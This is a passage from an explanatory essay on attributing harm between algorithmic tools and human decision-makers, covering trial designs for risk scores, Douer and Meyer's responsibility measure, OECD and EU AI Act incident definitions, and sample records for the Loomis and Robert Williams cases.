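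In one of their models, a judge becomes more willing to follow the tool as she sees its recommendations in a larger share of cases. Suppose that when she sees them in half of her cases, she follows 40% of those she would otherwise have rejected, and that when she sees them in every case, she follows 60%. Suppose also that the tool's recommendation is harsher than her own decision would have been in 30% of cases and never more lenient. A trial that withholds half the recommendations would find that the tool makes her demand cash from an extra 12% of defendants. If the court then adopted the tool for every case, the effect would be 18%.

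In another of Raji and Liu's models, a judge can act on only so many warnings, so she responds less as the tool flags more people as high risk. A trial that gives her half the scores would then overstate the effect of giving her all of them. In a third model, she loses trust as she notices mistakes, so a trial of an inaccurate tool would find less influence than a trial of an accurate one. Raji and Liu suggest showing some judges the tool's scores in every case and others in none, but such a trial needs many judges.

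When Raji and Liu reran the Dane County data with simulated judges, the choice of trial design changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges behaved as the models assume, so these results don't prove that the original estimates were wrong. The Dane County researchers had tested for spillover from one case to the next and found no significant sign of it. As Raji and Liu point out, however, that test shuffled the order of cases while keeping the share with scores the same, so it could not detect a judge reacting to that share. Whether real judges react this way is still unknown. An investigator should therefore be cautious about applying a trial's result to a court where every file includes a score.

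Varying the content of the output raises an ethical problem, because someone has to receive the worse score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem at a selective U.S. university. They trained two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information, one using a single year of past decisions and the other using two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from.

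Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily have produced (p = 0.21). The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, as it should have if officers were following the score they saw. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

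This is good evidence against heavy, mechanical reliance, but the score may still have had some influence. The data rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point. About 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so a one-point increase would mean about a quarter more admissions.

Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the result would be the same whether officers paid little attention to the score or took it seriously but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Officers of the second kind might still react strongly to a 2. Because every application had a score, the experiment also can't show what officers would have done without one.

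Lee and colleagues call the scores consequential inputs because officers admitted applicants with high scores at a higher rate. But the models were trained to predict the university's own decisions, so the same pattern would have appeared even if no officer had seen the scores.

A reviewer can write down her decision, see the algorithm's recommendation, and then confirm or change what she wrote. This is cheaper than a randomized trial and identifies which decisions changed, while a trial can only estimate how many. However, a reviewer who has committed herself may be reluctant to back down, so she may rely on the tool less than she would in normal work. The method also misses any influence the tool had by choosing which cases reached her. If an office uses the method routinely, though, that reluctance helps protect her independence, and the written record could later support or defeat the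 sign-off defense.

### Douer and Meyer's formula

Some engineers have tried to put a number on the human's share. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that, for a system that only classifies cases and leaves the decision to a person, comes down to this:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the decision and Y is the software's output. H is entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. For a choice between two options, entropy is 0 if the person always chooses the same one and 1 if she chooses each equally often. H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains in the decision once the output is known. The human's responsibility is 1 if the output gives no clue to the decision and 0 if the output fully determines it.

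Suppose a tool recommends refusing 400 claims and approving another 400, and reviewers follow it 95% of the time in each group. They refuse half the claims, so the entropy of their decisions, H(Z), is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces the entropy to about 0.29 bits. Dividing this by H(Z) gives the reviewers a responsibility score of about 0.29.

The reviewers would get the same 0.29 if they had never looked at the tool and had reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. The formula measures what the human added beyond what the software's output already predicted. In effect, it measures what would change without the human, whereas the sign-off defense depends on what would change without the software. A low score shows that the reviewers contributed little of their own, but not that the tool changed their decisions. Oddly, a reviewer who did the opposite of every recommendation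 would score 0, because anyone who knew the output could predict her decision.

The measure is more useful for designing a system than for investigating one. Under Douer and Meyer's assumptions, a person's share of responsibility falls below 20% when the software is more than twice as good as she is at telling two kinds of case apart, even if she makes the final decision. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested such predictions in two laboratory experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with both what participants did and how responsible they felt. The main exception was participants who were bad at the task, who relied on a better system less than they should have. The results lend some support to Green's doubts about human oversight.

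The formula needs many decisions made under stable conditions, and an investigator usually has only one. Douer and Meyer therefore offer a separate measure for a single event. It compares the person's final belief with what she would have believed from her own information alone and from the software's alone. Suppose a magistrate would put the chance that a man will flee at 30% from her own evidence alone and at 80% from the score alone, and she puts it at 70% after considering both. Her share is roughly 0.2, because her final belief is much closer to the software's. If both sources had separately led her to the same belief, her share would be 0.5.

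Nobody records these percentages at a four-minute hearing. Douer and Meyer concede that investigators usually see only what a person did, and their calculation assumes that she combined the information rationally, which is often in dispute. They add a measure of how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew. That measure is relevant to blame, but a reasonable decision can still depend on a false score. A dated note is more useful than either number for investigating a single case.

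### What counts as an AI incident

Organizations that collect reports of AI failures also have to decide whether to count cases in which a person made the final decision. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, including violations of human rights. An event can therefore count even if a person made a decision between the output and the harm, as long as the output helped cause the harm. If harm is only possible, the OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls the event a hazard.

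Article 73 of the EU AI Act uses the same phrase in requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 treats harm as direct if it would not have occurred without the AI system, and as indirect if it is a secondary effect. Examples of indirect harm include a physician choosing the wrong treatment because of an incorrect analysis of a medical image, and a person being refused a loan because a credit score wrongly flagged them.

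The examples are sensible, but the distinction muddles two separate questions, whether an outcome depended on the software and whether a person acted in between. If the physician would have treated the patient correctly after an accurate analysis, the harm passes the but-for test even though it came about through her decision. Under the draft, though, a human decision clearly does not take an event outside the rules. Freshfields, another law firm, notes one condition, that people were using the system as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. A police officer who treats a candidate match as an identification is misusing it, but after so many known cases a vendor could hardly call that misuse unforeseeable.

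The EU AI Act also sets a low standard of proof. A provider must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link," and generally within 15 days. This standard suits the duty, because the European Commission's notice on the draft, *AI Act* (2025), lists detecting risks early among its aims. A provider rarely has the reviewer's notes, so it could seldom prove within 15 days what she would have done without the algorithm's recommendation.

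The OECD and EU definitions may differ on harm involving accurate software. Face recognition correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank video, but police arrested him because they had the wrong clip. The OECD's definition covers harm from the use of a system, so his arrest seems to fit. The EU's definition requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of the system, and DLA Piper's examples from the draft, such as misclassifications and drops in accuracy, don't obviously include a correct match.

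The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, covers the wrongful arrests that The Washington Post investigated in *Incident 896*. The entry lists software developers, police departments and the people harmed, and it classifies the arrests under failures and limitations of AI systems. But the field for the entity presented as the "main cause" of the risk contains only "Human," a label that a machine assigned.

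One label can't describe eight different arrests, and a researcher who searched for incidents with AI as the main cause could miss all of them. The entry also dates Robert Williams's arrest to 2022, although police arrested him in January 2020 and the database dates a separate entry on a wrongful Detroit arrest to that month. The database is a useful index of cases, but an investigator should check the original records.

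### Wording that names both contributions

A better record would state what the software returned, what the person knew and did, and how likely it is that the outcome depended on the output. It would also give the evidence for that estimate. A standard form could read:

> [Software] returned [output]. [Person], who had authority to decide, also had [other evidence] and decided [decision]. Without the output, the outcome would [almost certainly / probably / possibly / probably not] have been different, because [evidence].

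"Unknown" should be an acceptable answer too. Here is the form applied, with small changes, to Eric Loomis's sentence:

The risk tool COMPAS rated Eric Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. Judge Scott Horne, who was free to disregard the scores, also had Loomis's criminal record and an account of the crime. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and cited risk tools among his reasons for rejecting probation. Loomis would probably have gone to prison without the scores, because his own lawyer asked for confinement. It is unknown whether the scores lengthened the sentence, though Horne later said they had no effect.

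The scores came with the presentence report, so the lawyer had presumably seen them before deciding what to ask for, and he might have made a more ambitious request without them. His request is still good evidence, but it isn't completely independent of the software.

The arrest of Robert Williams allows a firmer statement:

Face recognition software returned an expired license photo of Robert Williams among hundreds of candidates. Jennifer Coulson, a state police examiner, selected him as an investigative lead. Detective Donald Bussa showed Williams's photo to a consultant who had not witnessed the theft, then requested a warrant. According to Williams's complaint, Bussa never checked where Williams had been. Without the search, police would almost certainly not have arrested him, because they had no suspect before it and no independent evidence against him afterwards.

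Neither record assigns blame or divides it by percentage. A lawyer could use the second one to argue that Bussa was negligent, and an engineer could use it to ask why the software returned a full list of candidates for such a poor image. If there is room for only one line, "Detroit police arrest innocent man after false face match" mentions both the officers and the software. It is more complete than "Algorithm jails innocent man," which omits Bussa, or "Detective's error leads to wrongful arrest," which omits the face match, the only reason Bussa had heard of Williams.
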